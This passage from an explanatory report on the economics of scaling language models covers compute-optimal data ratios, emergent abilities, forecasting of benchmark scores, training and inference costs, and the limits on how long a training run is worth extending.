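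B also uses its training compute inefficiently. A model with 340 billion parameters trained on 5.8 trillion tokens takes the same compute to train, reaches a slightly lower loss and needs a third as much compute per token when it runs. A developer could match B's loss with two-thirds of B's training compute.

B still gains 2.6 times as much as the twofold model for five times the compute, a little less than the threefold advantage under Kaplan's formula. More importantly, B's gain shrinks from 16 percent under Kaplan's formula to 2 percent in the refit, because most of the remaining loss is a floor that no model can get below. The typical probability of the correct token rises from 14.2 percent in A to 14.7 percent in B and 15.3 percent in C.

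Such small differences in loss can still matter. By the same formula, Chinchilla's loss was only 0.026 lower than Gopher's, but Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU and 10.7 points higher on BIG-bench.

These losses are extrapolations, because B and C are about 60 times larger than the largest model in the data, which had 16 billion parameters. The standard error of the floor is 0.03, almost as much as the gain from A to B, but an error in the floor affects all the models equally and mostly cancels out in comparisons between them. Besiroglu's team also left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because the formula fitted them badly. B has 2 tokens per parameter, which is well above that level but still far from the ratio at which the data best support the formula.

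### Is 20 tokens per parameter still the best ratio?

Some later work finds that the ratio should rise with scale. In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained about 1,000 models, using 3 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. They argue that Hoffmann's formula is structurally flawed because it assumes that extra data helps small and large models equally, whereas in their runs the benefit depended on the model's size. In their own formula, Farseer, both the constant and the exponent of the data term change with N.

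Li and colleagues tested the two formulas on larger models and datasets than those used for fitting. Farseer's average error was 0.50 percent, compared with 2.68 percent for Hoffmann's formula. They estimate that 20 tokens per parameter is right only at around 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP, and that the best ratio rises steadily with more compute. Hoffmann's team had seen a hint of this, since the best model size seemed to grow more slowly at the highest compute levels.

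Li and colleagues also note that recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 follow the rising ratio. This is weak support, because developers use extra training tokens partly to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

Other studies find little or no rise in the ratio. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues found that Hoffmann's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15 percent, but whichever counts they used, the ratio was about 20 and fell slightly as compute grew. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reanalyzed the Farseer runs and found that the best model size grows as the square root of compute, which keeps the ratio constant. *Skaling* (2026) supports Li's criticism of the formula more than the conclusion about the ratio. On the full Farseer data, a formula that links size and data had about a third of the error of Hoffmann's formula when predicting larger models, but the two formulas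 had almost equal errors in the most distant predictions.

The original data cannot settle the question. Besiroglu and colleagues found that it is consistent with an optimal ratio of anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly model C's compute. They also cite work by the developer DeepSeek in which the optimal ratio was lower for higher-quality data.

The dispute over the best ratio of tokens to parameters matters less for the loss than for the amount of text needed, because loss changes little near the best ratio. According to the refit, a developer that trains a model twice as large as it should be, and so misses the best ratio by a factor of four, wastes about 16 percent of its compute. A trillion-parameter model needs 20 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, and 80 trillion at 80.

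### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Developers, however, sell a model's abilities rather than its loss, and in GPT-3 some abilities had jumped while the loss fell smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. The score stays near chance over several orders of magnitude of compute and then rises well above it.

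| Ability | Training compute at which it appeared (FLOP) | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | 2.3 × 10²² | GPT-3, 13 billion |
| Solving math word problems better by writing out the steps | 1.3 × 10²³ | LaMDA, 68 billion |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | 3.1 × 10²³ | GPT-3, 175 billion |
| TruthfulQA | 5.0 × 10²³ | Gopher, 280 billion |
| WiC, whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | PaLM, 540 billion |

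WiC is the most instructive case for a developer considering a much larger model. OpenAI suspected that GPT-3 failed this benchmark because of its left-to-right design. PaLM shared that design and also failed at 62 billion parameters, with about as much compute as GPT-3. With 540 billion parameters and more compute, PaLM scored above chance, even though its design was still left-to-right.

Some training methods also worked only above a certain model size. Training to follow written instructions made models with up to 8 billion parameters worse at unfamiliar tasks, and helped only at around 100 billion. But another team soon got a similar benefit in smaller models of a different design. Wei and colleagues therefore did not treat the thresholds as fixed. Better data or training can lower them. For example, Chinchilla did well with 70 billion parameters on MMLU subjects where Gopher had needed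 280 billion.

The models in these comparisons also differ greatly in size. GPT-3's two largest versions had 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so a score that rose steadily between those sizes would look like a jump.

### How the choice of score can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model must produce an answer of several tokens, and gets credit only if every token is right. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in size halves its loss on the answer's tokens:

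| Relative size | 1x | 10x | 100x | 1,000x | 10,000x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Probability of getting one token right | 20% | 45% | 67% | 82% | 90% |
| Probability of getting all 5 tokens right | 0.03% | 2% | 14% | 37% | 61% |
| Probability of getting all 10 tokens right | under 0.001% | 0.03% | 2% | 14% | 37% |

The loss falls by the same factor at every step. But when answers are ten tokens long, the first two models would score zero on any test of ordinary length, and the ability would seem to appear suddenly in the third or fourth. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored published results with measures that give partial credit, and most of the jumps became smooth curves. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that larger models do perform better, but that there was no evidence of a whole greater than the sum of its parts.

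Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers was improving in small models whose scores were still close to chance. But they thought strict scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because scores also jump on multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to pick an option. On these tests, a model can assign more and more probability to the correct answer and still choose a wrong option that it rates slightly higher.

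*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer's team accepted that some real discontinuities might exist. It reports abrupt changes within small models even on continuous scales. This is limited evidence about models thousands of times larger, but it counts against the idea that every jump comes from how models are scored.

The scoring explanation is only partly reassuring for the developer. Customers often care about the strict score, since a program with one wrong line may not run, so a jump in that score is a real change in what the model is good for. A developer can use the explanation to anticipate the jump by measuring the probability of the correct answer in small models, extending that smooth curve, and converting the result into the strict score. This requires knowing how the conversion works for each task, and Wei and colleagues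 noted that they could not determine from their loss measurements at what scale a score would start to rise.

### How well compute predicts benchmark scores

The simplest forecasts of benchmark scores use training compute alone. Owen (2024) fitted S-shaped curves in which scores rise from chance level to a maximum as the logarithm of compute increases. Other forecasts start from loss. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), Lourie and colleagues found in 2025 that most fits of both kinds fail to extrapolate reliably.

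The paper's experiment shows how this can happen. It fitted curves to the first 80,000 steps of a training run and used them to predict scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, the curve based on loss fitted the early data well but predicted scores about 9 percentage points too high. A curve based on a measure built from the task itself was off by only 0.3 points. Overall loss averages over all kinds of text, so its relationship to any one skill can shift during training.

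Forecasts of task scores are also more accurate when they first predict the model's loss on the task's answers and then use that loss to predict the score. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) used this approach to predict the scores of two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, from models with at most 1.3 billion. Its predictions were within 2 points of the actual scores on four tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag, and were off by an average of 4 points across all tasks.

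*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted accuracy directly from compute. Its average error was below 3 points for models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit. However, it fitted its curves only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The method can therefore predict how an ability will improve once it has appeared, but not when a new one will appear.

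A forecast's accuracy also depends on how much more compute the target model uses than the models used to fit the curve. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested forecasts of how often models solve problems that require them to write out an answer. On the one benchmark it examined, the forecasts were useful, with relative errors of around 10 percent, when the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. When the fit included only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted curves became unreliable.

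These successes mostly concern averages over many questions, and single tasks are much harder to forecast. The forum post *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* compared how much each task improved from one model size to the next. Tasks that had improved quickly between PaLM's 8-billion and 62-billion versions were hardly more likely to improve quickly between 62 and 540 billion, and earlier gains explained only 4 percent of the variation in later ones. Some of this is due to random noise in the scores, which weakens any such correlation. Even so, a developer that sees a task improve quickly has little reason to expect the same from the next model.

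### A model ten times larger than any yet trained

Suppose model A is the largest model in the world and its developer wants to know what B or C would be like. Loss is the easiest thing to predict. In one test, Li and colleagues predicted the loss of a 25-billion-parameter model, more than ten times beyond the scale they had fitted, with an error of 0.47 percent. Loss is expected to fall by 2 percent from A to B and 4 percent from A to C, so an error of that size would be about a quarter of B's gain and an eighth of C's. Hoffmann's formula had an average error of 2.68 percent in the same tests, which is too large to predict reliably whether B would be better than A at all. The developer therefore has to fit its own formula carefully, using its own data and training methods.

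Forecasts of average benchmark scores are less certain. B has ten times A's compute, a little beyond the 6.7-fold range in which accuracy forecasts were off by less than 3 points. C has a hundred times A's compute, at the edge of the range in which forecasts of written answers were still accurate. An error of 3 or 4 points is also large compared with the gain, since the last tenfold increase in GPT-3's size added about 6 points on SuperGLUE.

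Post-training adds further uncertainty because it changes the model people use. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar pretraining compute differ widely in how well they reason and follow instructions. It therefore tries to estimate the score that good post-training can reach with a given amount of compute, which is more useful to a developer than the average score.

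Tasks at which A performs no better than chance are the least predictable. Some may start to work in B or C, as WiC did in PaLM, while others may stay at chance. If the developer can find a smooth measure of progress on such a task, it may get some warning. Otherwise it can first train an intermediate model with a tenth of C's compute. The developer would then only have to forecast over a tenfold increase in compute, where forecasts are better, but the extra model would add 10 percent to the compute bill and delay C's release.

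## 2023 and 2024: what it costs to train ahead of the trend

An estimate in FLOP becomes an estimate in dollars once the developer knows how fast its chips work and what an hour on one of them costs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

Cost = training compute / (peak chip speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

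Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

### Models A, B and C in dollars

At an assumed 40 percent utilization, a chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about that of Nvidia's H100, delivers 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour. The assumed price is $2 per chip-hour, which Epoch AI gives as the general rate for an H100.

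| | Model A | Twice A's size, same data | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Chip-hours | 0.83 million | 1.7 million | 8.3 million | 83 million |
| Cost | $1.7 million | $3.3 million | $17 million | $167 million |
| Time on 100,000 chips | 8 hours | 17 hours | 3.5 days | 35 days |

The times assume the work divides perfectly among the chips. A's work would not, because the updates happen one after another and each can keep only a limited number of chips busy.

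For the H800, which has the H100's peak speed but slower memory and connections, Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent utilization and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Across those ranges, training model C costs between $140 million and $670 million.

Reinforcement learning uses chips even less efficiently, because much of the work is generating attempts. For model B, the 10²⁵ FLOP for a trillion tokens of attempts would cost $56 million at 10 percent utilization, which is within the ranges that Denain and Wu consider. That is more than three times the cost of its pretraining, even though pretraining takes slightly more compute. A developer that counts only FLOP will therefore underestimate the cost of post-training.

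### Chip time, the cluster and the experiments

The $167 million pays for time on chips that are already bought and connected. Assuming, for illustration, that each chip costs $40,000 including its share of the servers and network, a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $4 billion, or 24 times as much as the training run.

The gap was similar for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the hardware cost $800 million to acquire but the final training run cost only $40 million in hardware and energy. For hardware, they counted the value the chips lost during the run, at a rate of about 28 percent a year as better chips come out. By this method, 35 days on the $4 billion cluster cost about 3 percent of its value, or $120 million before electricity. Estimates based on rental prices are about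 twice as high on average in their data, because developers usually own their chips or have private agreements.

Both numbers matter to a developer considering a much larger model. The cluster can serve customers or train other models after the run, so counting its full price toward one model would overstate that model's cost. But the developer or its cloud provider still has to come up with the $4 billion beforehand, and will be left with an expensive cluster if the model disappoints.

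Before the final run, developers also pay to test ideas on smaller models, generate training data and train models that they never release. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute in total as the final run alone, based on evidence from GPT-3, two other large models and Meta's infrastructure. They estimated that the hardware for GPT-4's whole development cost $90 million. Pay for researchers and engineers, including equity, made up 29 to 49 percent of the total development cost of the four models they examined. That share changed little between GPT-3, which listed 25 contributors, and GPT-4, which listed 284, so staff costs had grown along with the models.

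Company accounts show a much larger gap between the final runs and everything else. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. Only about $500 million of the R&D compute spending went to the final runs of released models. These included GPT-4.5, whose cost Epoch estimated from the size of the cluster and the length of the run. The figures rest on press reports of documents shown to investors before the year ended. Epoch also had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread its research costs over.

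Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that published their accounts when they went public. Final runs made up 22.6 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. The shares would be somewhat different if measured in FLOP, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs.

OpenAI's R&D spending was about ten times the cost of its final runs, well above Cottier's upper figure of four. Cottier's team counted only the work that led to one model, while a company's yearly budget also covers basic research, abandoned projects and work on later models. A run ten times larger also doesn't necessarily need ten times the experiments, because a developer can test most ideas on small models. Model C might therefore need a few hundred million dollars of compute in total, rather than the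 $1.7 billion that OpenAI's ratio would suggest.

The company that goes first pays for most of this exploration. Denain and Wu reason that a follower can learn which ideas work from publications, rumors or the leading model's outputs, and so reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. If so, followers should spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. The evidence for this is weak, because Z.ai does not fit the prediction, and MiniMax does but its share falls to about 12 percent when its video models are excluded.

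### How fast the costs have grown

Cottier and colleagues estimated costs for 41 models, each among the ten with the most training compute when it came out. The cost of the final training run had grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on rental prices gave almost the same rate. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million, they projected that the most expensive run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in April 2024 that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single run within the year.

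More recent estimates show faster growth. Epoch AI now puts the rise in training costs at 3.5x a year and the improvement in chip performance per dollar at 1.49x. The product, 5.2x, matches the fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of that growth comes from higher spending and a quarter from better performance per dollar. A developer that wants to train ahead of the trend must therefore outspend rivals whose budgets more than triple every year.

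Developers rarely disclose what a single training run costs, but their total compute spending is far higher in 2026 than it was in 2024. Anthropic's IPO filing shows that it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts third-quarter spending at nearly $10 billion. That agrees with Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), which reports that these expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, over the first nine months. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

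A frontier run in 2026 probably cost between several hundred million and a few billion dollars, so model C would no longer be an unusual expense. If Anthropic spent a tenth of its R&D compute on final runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, all its final runs in the first half of 2026 together cost about $600 million. Extending GPT-4's $40 million cost to November 2026 gives $1 billion at Cottier's growth rate and $4 billion at Epoch's newer one.

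### Ways to get a larger model early

The compute used in a training run is the number of chips times their speed, their utilization and the length of the run. A developer that wants more compute than the trend would give it can buy or rent more chips, take chips from other work, or train for longer.

Buying more chips takes time as well as money. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic links its recent growth in revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and says that compute bought at short notice usually costs more per unit. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front and takes about two years to build. A developer that suddenly decides to train a far larger model can therefore do so only if it or someone else ordered the chips long before.

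The developer also pays a premium for being early. Training Model B costs $17 million today. Training compute grows tenfold in 17 months on trend, and if rental prices track performance per dollar, training B would cost $9.4 million by then. Better methods would lower the cost further, since Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, with a range from twofold to sixfold. At the threefold rate, a model as capable as B would cost about $2 million after 17 months, so a developer that trains B now pays about eight times as much as one that waits.

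A company can train a larger model without waiting for new chips by using a larger share of the chips it has. At $2 an hour, OpenAI's R&D compute budget for 2024 would have paid for model C 30 times over. A company that raised the share of its R&D compute going to final runs from 10 to 50 percent could make them five times larger, about what the trend adds in a year. It could do this only once, because even a share of 100 percent would make them only ten times larger than they were at 10 percent.

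Companies have had enough computing capacity to train ahead of the trend. Epoch AI says the growth of training runs has slowed while companies have kept building data centers. It reports that compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. At the rate of chip improvement given above, this buys about 6 times as much compute each year at Anthropic and 4.5 times as much at OpenAI.

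The training time of frontier language models has also risen, by about 1.4x a year since 2020, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. But extending a run delays the model. Going from three months to six doubles the compute, while the trend rises only 1.5-fold in the extra three months, so the model ends up further above the trend. Going from six months to twelve doubles the compute again, but the trend rises 2.2-fold in the meantime, so the model ends up lower relative to the trend.

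### When a run is too long

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) generalized this argument in *The longest training run*. A developer has a fixed budget and wants the best model it can get by a deadline. If it starts later, it can buy better chips but has less time to use them.

Suppose that the compute a dollar buys per unit of time grows exponentially at a rate g. A run of length L that ends at the deadline must start L years earlier, so its total compute is proportional to

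L × e^(−gL)

The first factor is how long the chips run, and the second is the penalty for buying them early. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − gL = 0, so the best length is L = 1/g. Starting earlier increases total compute until the run reaches this length, after which using older chips loses more compute than the extra time adds. If a run is longer than this, a rival with the same budget can start later, train for closer to the best length, and finish on the same day with more compute.

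In 2022, the performance of chips per dollar grew at a rate of about 0.28 a year, which gives a limit of 3.6 years. Better methods and growing budgets are further reasons to wait, and their growth rates add to g. These are the limits after corrections in 2023 and 2026:

| What improves while the developer waits | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years |
| Chips and methods | 1.2 years |
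| Chips and budgets | 9.1 months |
| Chips, methods and budgets, with new chips added during the run | 10.2 months |
| Chips, methods and budgets | 6.5 months |

Growing budgets matter less if the developer can add chips during a run, because it then doesn't have to delay the start until it has more money. Epoch AI considers this feasible and bases its newer estimate on chips and methods alone. With methods improving 3x a year and chips 1.35x, g is 1.4 and the limit is 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2. The 1.49x now measured for chips would lower the limit to 8 months. If runs keep lengthening at the present rate, they will reach the limit around May 2027, but the date could be anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029. Any further growth in compute would then have to come from more or better chips.

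A developer loses little effective compute by overrunning the limit by a few months, but a multiyear run would be a serious mistake. By the formula above with g at 1.4, a six-month run and a twelve-month run each get 94 percent of the effective compute of the best run. This falls to 70 percent at 18 months and 46 percent at two years.

### Do developers actually choose this way?

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a study from a 2023 mentorship program that Epoch's researchers ran with Harvard students, compared the argument with 95 training runs. The longest had lasted six months, which ruled out the strictest limit, then 5.4 months, but was consistent with all the others.

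Developers' chip choices fitted the argument poorly. The average run used a chip model released 2.54 years earlier, with about half the performance per dollar of the best one available, whereas developers who were delaying runs to get better hardware should have been using recent chips. Longer runs did not use worse chips than shorter ones, though they should have if developers faced the supposed tradeoff. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said that neither they nor other researchers generally planned runs this way, partly because large jumps in hardware are hard to foresee.

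The study also criticizes the argument's assumptions. New chips come out every one or two years, so delaying a run by three months usually brings no better chip. The owner can keep using the hardware or rent it out after the run, but the argument treats it as worthless. If a developer could rent any number of chips for any length of time, it would do best to wait until the last moment and then rent an enormous number. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that their argument does not apply to small renters.

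This is good evidence that developers did not choose run lengths by this calculation, but weaker evidence on whether very long runs are worthwhile. Sevilla and colleagues had already answered this point, arguing that developers need not calculate anything because those whose runs are far from the best length will fall behind. Most runs in the sample were also modest, and even the study's separate analysis of larger runs set the threshold at 10²⁰ FLOP, about three thousand times less than GPT-3 used. Improving methods also give developers a reason to avoid long runs when no new chip is coming, and they contribute most of g in Epoch's newer estimate. The study concludes that the limits remain plausible, and its crude extrapolation puts the longest run in 2030 at about 6.6 months.

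### What else a tenfold step puts at risk

A developer can find many mistakes cheaply in small models, but some appear only at full scale. Sevilla and colleagues note that bugs sometimes force developers to discard a half-finished run. That would waste less than a million dollars for model A, but $83 million and more than two weeks on 100,000 chips for model C. Even a mistake that does not ruin the model may be too expensive to correct, as with the test material left in GPT-3's training data.

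Hardware failures also become more frequent as clusters grow. When Meta trained its GPT-3-sized model OPT on 128 servers, it could not go more than a day or two without a failure that needed manual repair. With eight chips per server, a cluster of 100,000 chips has about 100 times as many servers. At the same failure rate per server, it would have such a failure every 15 to 30 minutes. Developers can limit the damage by saving the model's state often and replacing faulty machines automatically, but each interruption still wastes chip time. If failures and waiting reduced utilization from 40 to 30 percent, model C would cost $222 million and take 46 days.

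If no single site has enough chips, the developer can spread the run over several. Epoch AI expects this to be one way developers respond once longer runs stop being useful. The sites must regularly combine their results. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, this means sending two terabytes, which takes 16 seconds over a connection of one terabit per second. The developer must either leave the chips idle during each transfer or combine the results less often, which may make the training less effective.

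The harm from taking chips away from research appears only in later models. If the share of compute for final runs rises from 10 to 50 percent, the share left for experiments falls from 90 to 50 percent, a cut of 44 percent. If progress in methods slowed in proportion, after a year the developer's methods would be about five months behind where they would otherwise have been. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since the most promising experiments would go ahead anyway and the developer would also learn from the large run itself. Still, the developer would have to make up the lost research before its methods caught up.

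## 2023 to 2025: the cost of running large models, and why frontier models became smaller

When demand for AI products surged in 2023, the cost of running large models became a strong reason to build smaller ones. Model B needs ten times model A's compute per token, but how much more it costs to run also depends on how fast the chips read their memory and exchange results, and on how many people use the model at once.

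### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A model processes all the tokens of a prompt together, so the chips load each block of parameters from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens. This makes arithmetic the bottleneck, and the cost of processing input therefore rises with the number of active parameters.

Writing output is less efficient because each new token depends on the one before it. To write one token for one user, the chips must read every parameter of a dense model from memory and then use it for only two operations. Operators spread this effort by writing the next token for many users in the same pass, a practice known as batching. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, starts from a simple case in which one pass takes as long as the slower of two processes:

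- Reading the parameters: bytes per parameter × N / memory bandwidth
- Doing the arithmetic: 2N × batch size / chip speed

The break-even batch is the number of users at which computation takes as long as reading the model's weights from memory. Both times are proportional to the number of parameters, N, so the break-even batch depends on the chip and not on the model. An Nvidia H100 can do 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second and read 3.3 terabytes a second from memory, which gives a break-even batch of about 300 users. With far fewer users, the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. Adding users beyond 300 makes everyone wait longer without lowering the cost per token.

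Suppose an operator stores model A at one byte per parameter, or 100 gigabytes (GB) in all, on a server with eight H100s at $2 per chip-hour:

| Users in the batch | Time per token | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 milliseconds | $17 |
| 30 | 3.8 milliseconds | $0.56 |
| 300 | 3.8 milliseconds | $0.06 |
| 3,000 | 38 milliseconds | $0.06 |

Real costs are higher, because these figures leave out communication between chips and the memory that each user's context takes up. Erdil estimates that at practical speeds, chips use a fifth to a third as much of their arithmetic capacity when generating output tokens as when processing input tokens. This helps explain why companies charge more for output tokens.

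### The cost of long contexts

A model stores intermediate results (the KV cache) for every token in the context and reads them again each time it generates a new token. Batching does not reduce these reads, because each user has a different context.

Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, stores about 360 KB for each token of context. With a context of 100,000 tokens, it reads 36 GB per user for every token it writes. Its parameters take up 244 GB, so with more than seven such users, the stored contexts take longer to read than the parameters. At H100 prices, reading a user's stored context costs about $6 per million output tokens, however many users share the chips.

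Developers can reduce this cost without shrinking the model. DeepSeek-V3 compresses the stored results to about 60 kilobytes per token, a sixth of Mistral's figure, but this requires more arithmetic. Epoch AI infers from response times that Anthropic has also cut the work needed for long contexts, and by more than OpenAI has in the models tested.

A model's speed depends on its shape as well as its size. Bian, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture*, trained more than 200 small models and used the results to design one with 3 billion parameters. It produced up to 42 percent more tokens per second than Meta's Llama 3.2 model of the same size, with slightly better accuracy. The price or speed of a closed model is therefore only a rough guide to its size.

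### A model that fits in one server and a model that does not

Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory between them. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, fits into this if the operator stores each parameter in 8 bits, but not in 16. GPT-4 is far too large at 16 bits. OpenAI has not published its design, so Erdil used an unofficial account by Dylan Patel and Gerald Wong, and elsewhere he gives its size as 1.8 trillion parameters. These are the setups that his full model selects for customers who value speed highly:

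| | Llama 3.1 405B, 8-bit | Llama 3.1 405B, 16-bit | GPT-4, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for parameters | 405 GB | 810 GB | 3,600 GB |
| H100s used | 8 | 23 | 100 |
| Users in the batch | 58 | 26 | 213 |
| Tokens per second for each user | 61 | 71 | 61 |
| Cost per million output tokens | $1.31 | $7.33 | $4.53 |

The cost per token is the hourly price of the chips divided by the number of tokens they generate in an hour. For the 8-bit Llama, eight chips cost $16 an hour and generate about 12.7 million tokens in that time, or $1.26 per million tokens, close to Erdil's figure.

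The same model costs more than five times as much at 16 bits, partly because there are twice as many bytes to read and the arithmetic is slower, and partly because of the 16 percent higher speed. The operator also has to split the model across servers. H100s in the same server can send each other 450 GB a second, while the links between servers carry only 50 GB a second per chip.

Delay is often a bigger problem than bandwidth. When an operator splits each layer of a model across chips, the chips must combine their partial results about four times per layer. By Erdil's formula, each exchange takes at least 9 microseconds within one server and 27 microseconds across 100 chips. For a dense model with 120 layers, the exchanges add 4 milliseconds per pass on one server and 13 milliseconds on 100 chips. If each pass produced one token, the 13-millisecond delay alone would limit a user to 77 tokens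 a second.

Adding chips therefore speeds up a large model only to a point, because each chip has less to read but the exchanges between chips take longer. Larger models also have more layers and so need more exchanges. Erdil derives a rule of thumb from these effects that the top speed of a dense model is inversely proportional to the square root of its size. Google's PaLM models fit this rule well, with best times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. A dense model ten times larger would be about three times slower, even for a customer willing to pay for the fastest service.

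Operators can recover some of the speed with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model accepts each token with 80 percent probability, a draft of four yields about three tokens per pass. According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a short companion to Erdil's paper, this can double the speed at the same cost. The setups in the table already include speculative decoding.

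### Choosing a model's size when many people will use it

Hoffmann and colleagues had looked for the lowest loss at a fixed training cost. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, instead fixed the loss and looked for the cheapest way to train and run a model that reaches it. If customers will use T tokens over the model's lifetime, the developer should minimize

6ND + 2NT

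while keeping the loss E + a/N^α + b/D^β constant. A slightly smaller N lowers both parts of the bill, but the developer must raise D to make up for it, which adds only to the training part. At the best point the two effects cancel:

α × a/N^α = β × b/D^β × (1 + T/3D)

This is the condition for the best split of training compute, except for the final bracket. With no customers, T is zero and the bracket equals 1. When T reaches 3D, running the model takes as much compute as training it did, and the bracket equals 2. The developer should then accept a larger loss from limited size and make up for it with more data.

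Sardana and colleagues solved the problem numerically with Hoffmann's original coefficients. A developer that would otherwise train a 13-billion-parameter model, and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens in use, can save 17 percent of the total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer. If the developer would otherwise train a 30-billion-parameter model and expects 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data, which saves 28 percent.

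The corrected formula by Besiroglu and colleagues gives these alternatives to model A, all with the same predicted loss:

| | Model A | Half the size | Three-tenths of the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 billion | 50 billion | 30 billion |
| Training tokens | 2 trillion | 5.2 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Total after 1 trillion tokens of use | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
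| Total after 10 trillion | 3.2 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Total after 100 trillion | 21.2 | 11.6 | 9.6 |

The 50-billion-parameter model takes 31 percent more compute to train than model A, but after 3.7 trillion tokens of use it has used less compute in total. A service that handles a trillion tokens a day would reach that point in four days. After about 50 trillion tokens, the 30-billion-parameter model uses the least compute in total.

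A rough estimate of how many tokens a model will process in its lifetime is often enough to use the method, although Bian and colleagues object that it is impractical because a developer would have to know the number in advance. A company that expects its model to be heavily used for months knows that the total will exceed 3.7 trillion tokens, even if the company cannot say by how much.

The case for a smaller model is even stronger in dollars than in compute. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips reach 50 percent utilization in training and 1 percent when generating output. Under those assumptions, a 70-billion-parameter model that processes 2 trillion tokens in use needs only 1.3 percent more compute than the most compute-efficient alternative, but costs 36 percent more than the cheapest one. The 1 percent figure is pessimistic for a busy service with large batches, so the true cost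 gap is probably smaller.

### How far extra data can replace size

Sardana and colleagues also tested whether small models keep improving with so much data. They trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling up to the highest ratios, though they tested those only on the smallest model. Lower loss closely corresponded to higher average benchmark scores.

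However, the gains at high ratios of training tokens to parameters were smaller than a formula fitted to ordinary ratios would predict. Hoffmann's runs rarely exceeded 100 tokens per parameter, so the figures above for the 30-billion-parameter model, which needs about 660, are probably too favorable. The 50-billion-parameter model needs only 105, which is close to the range of those runs.

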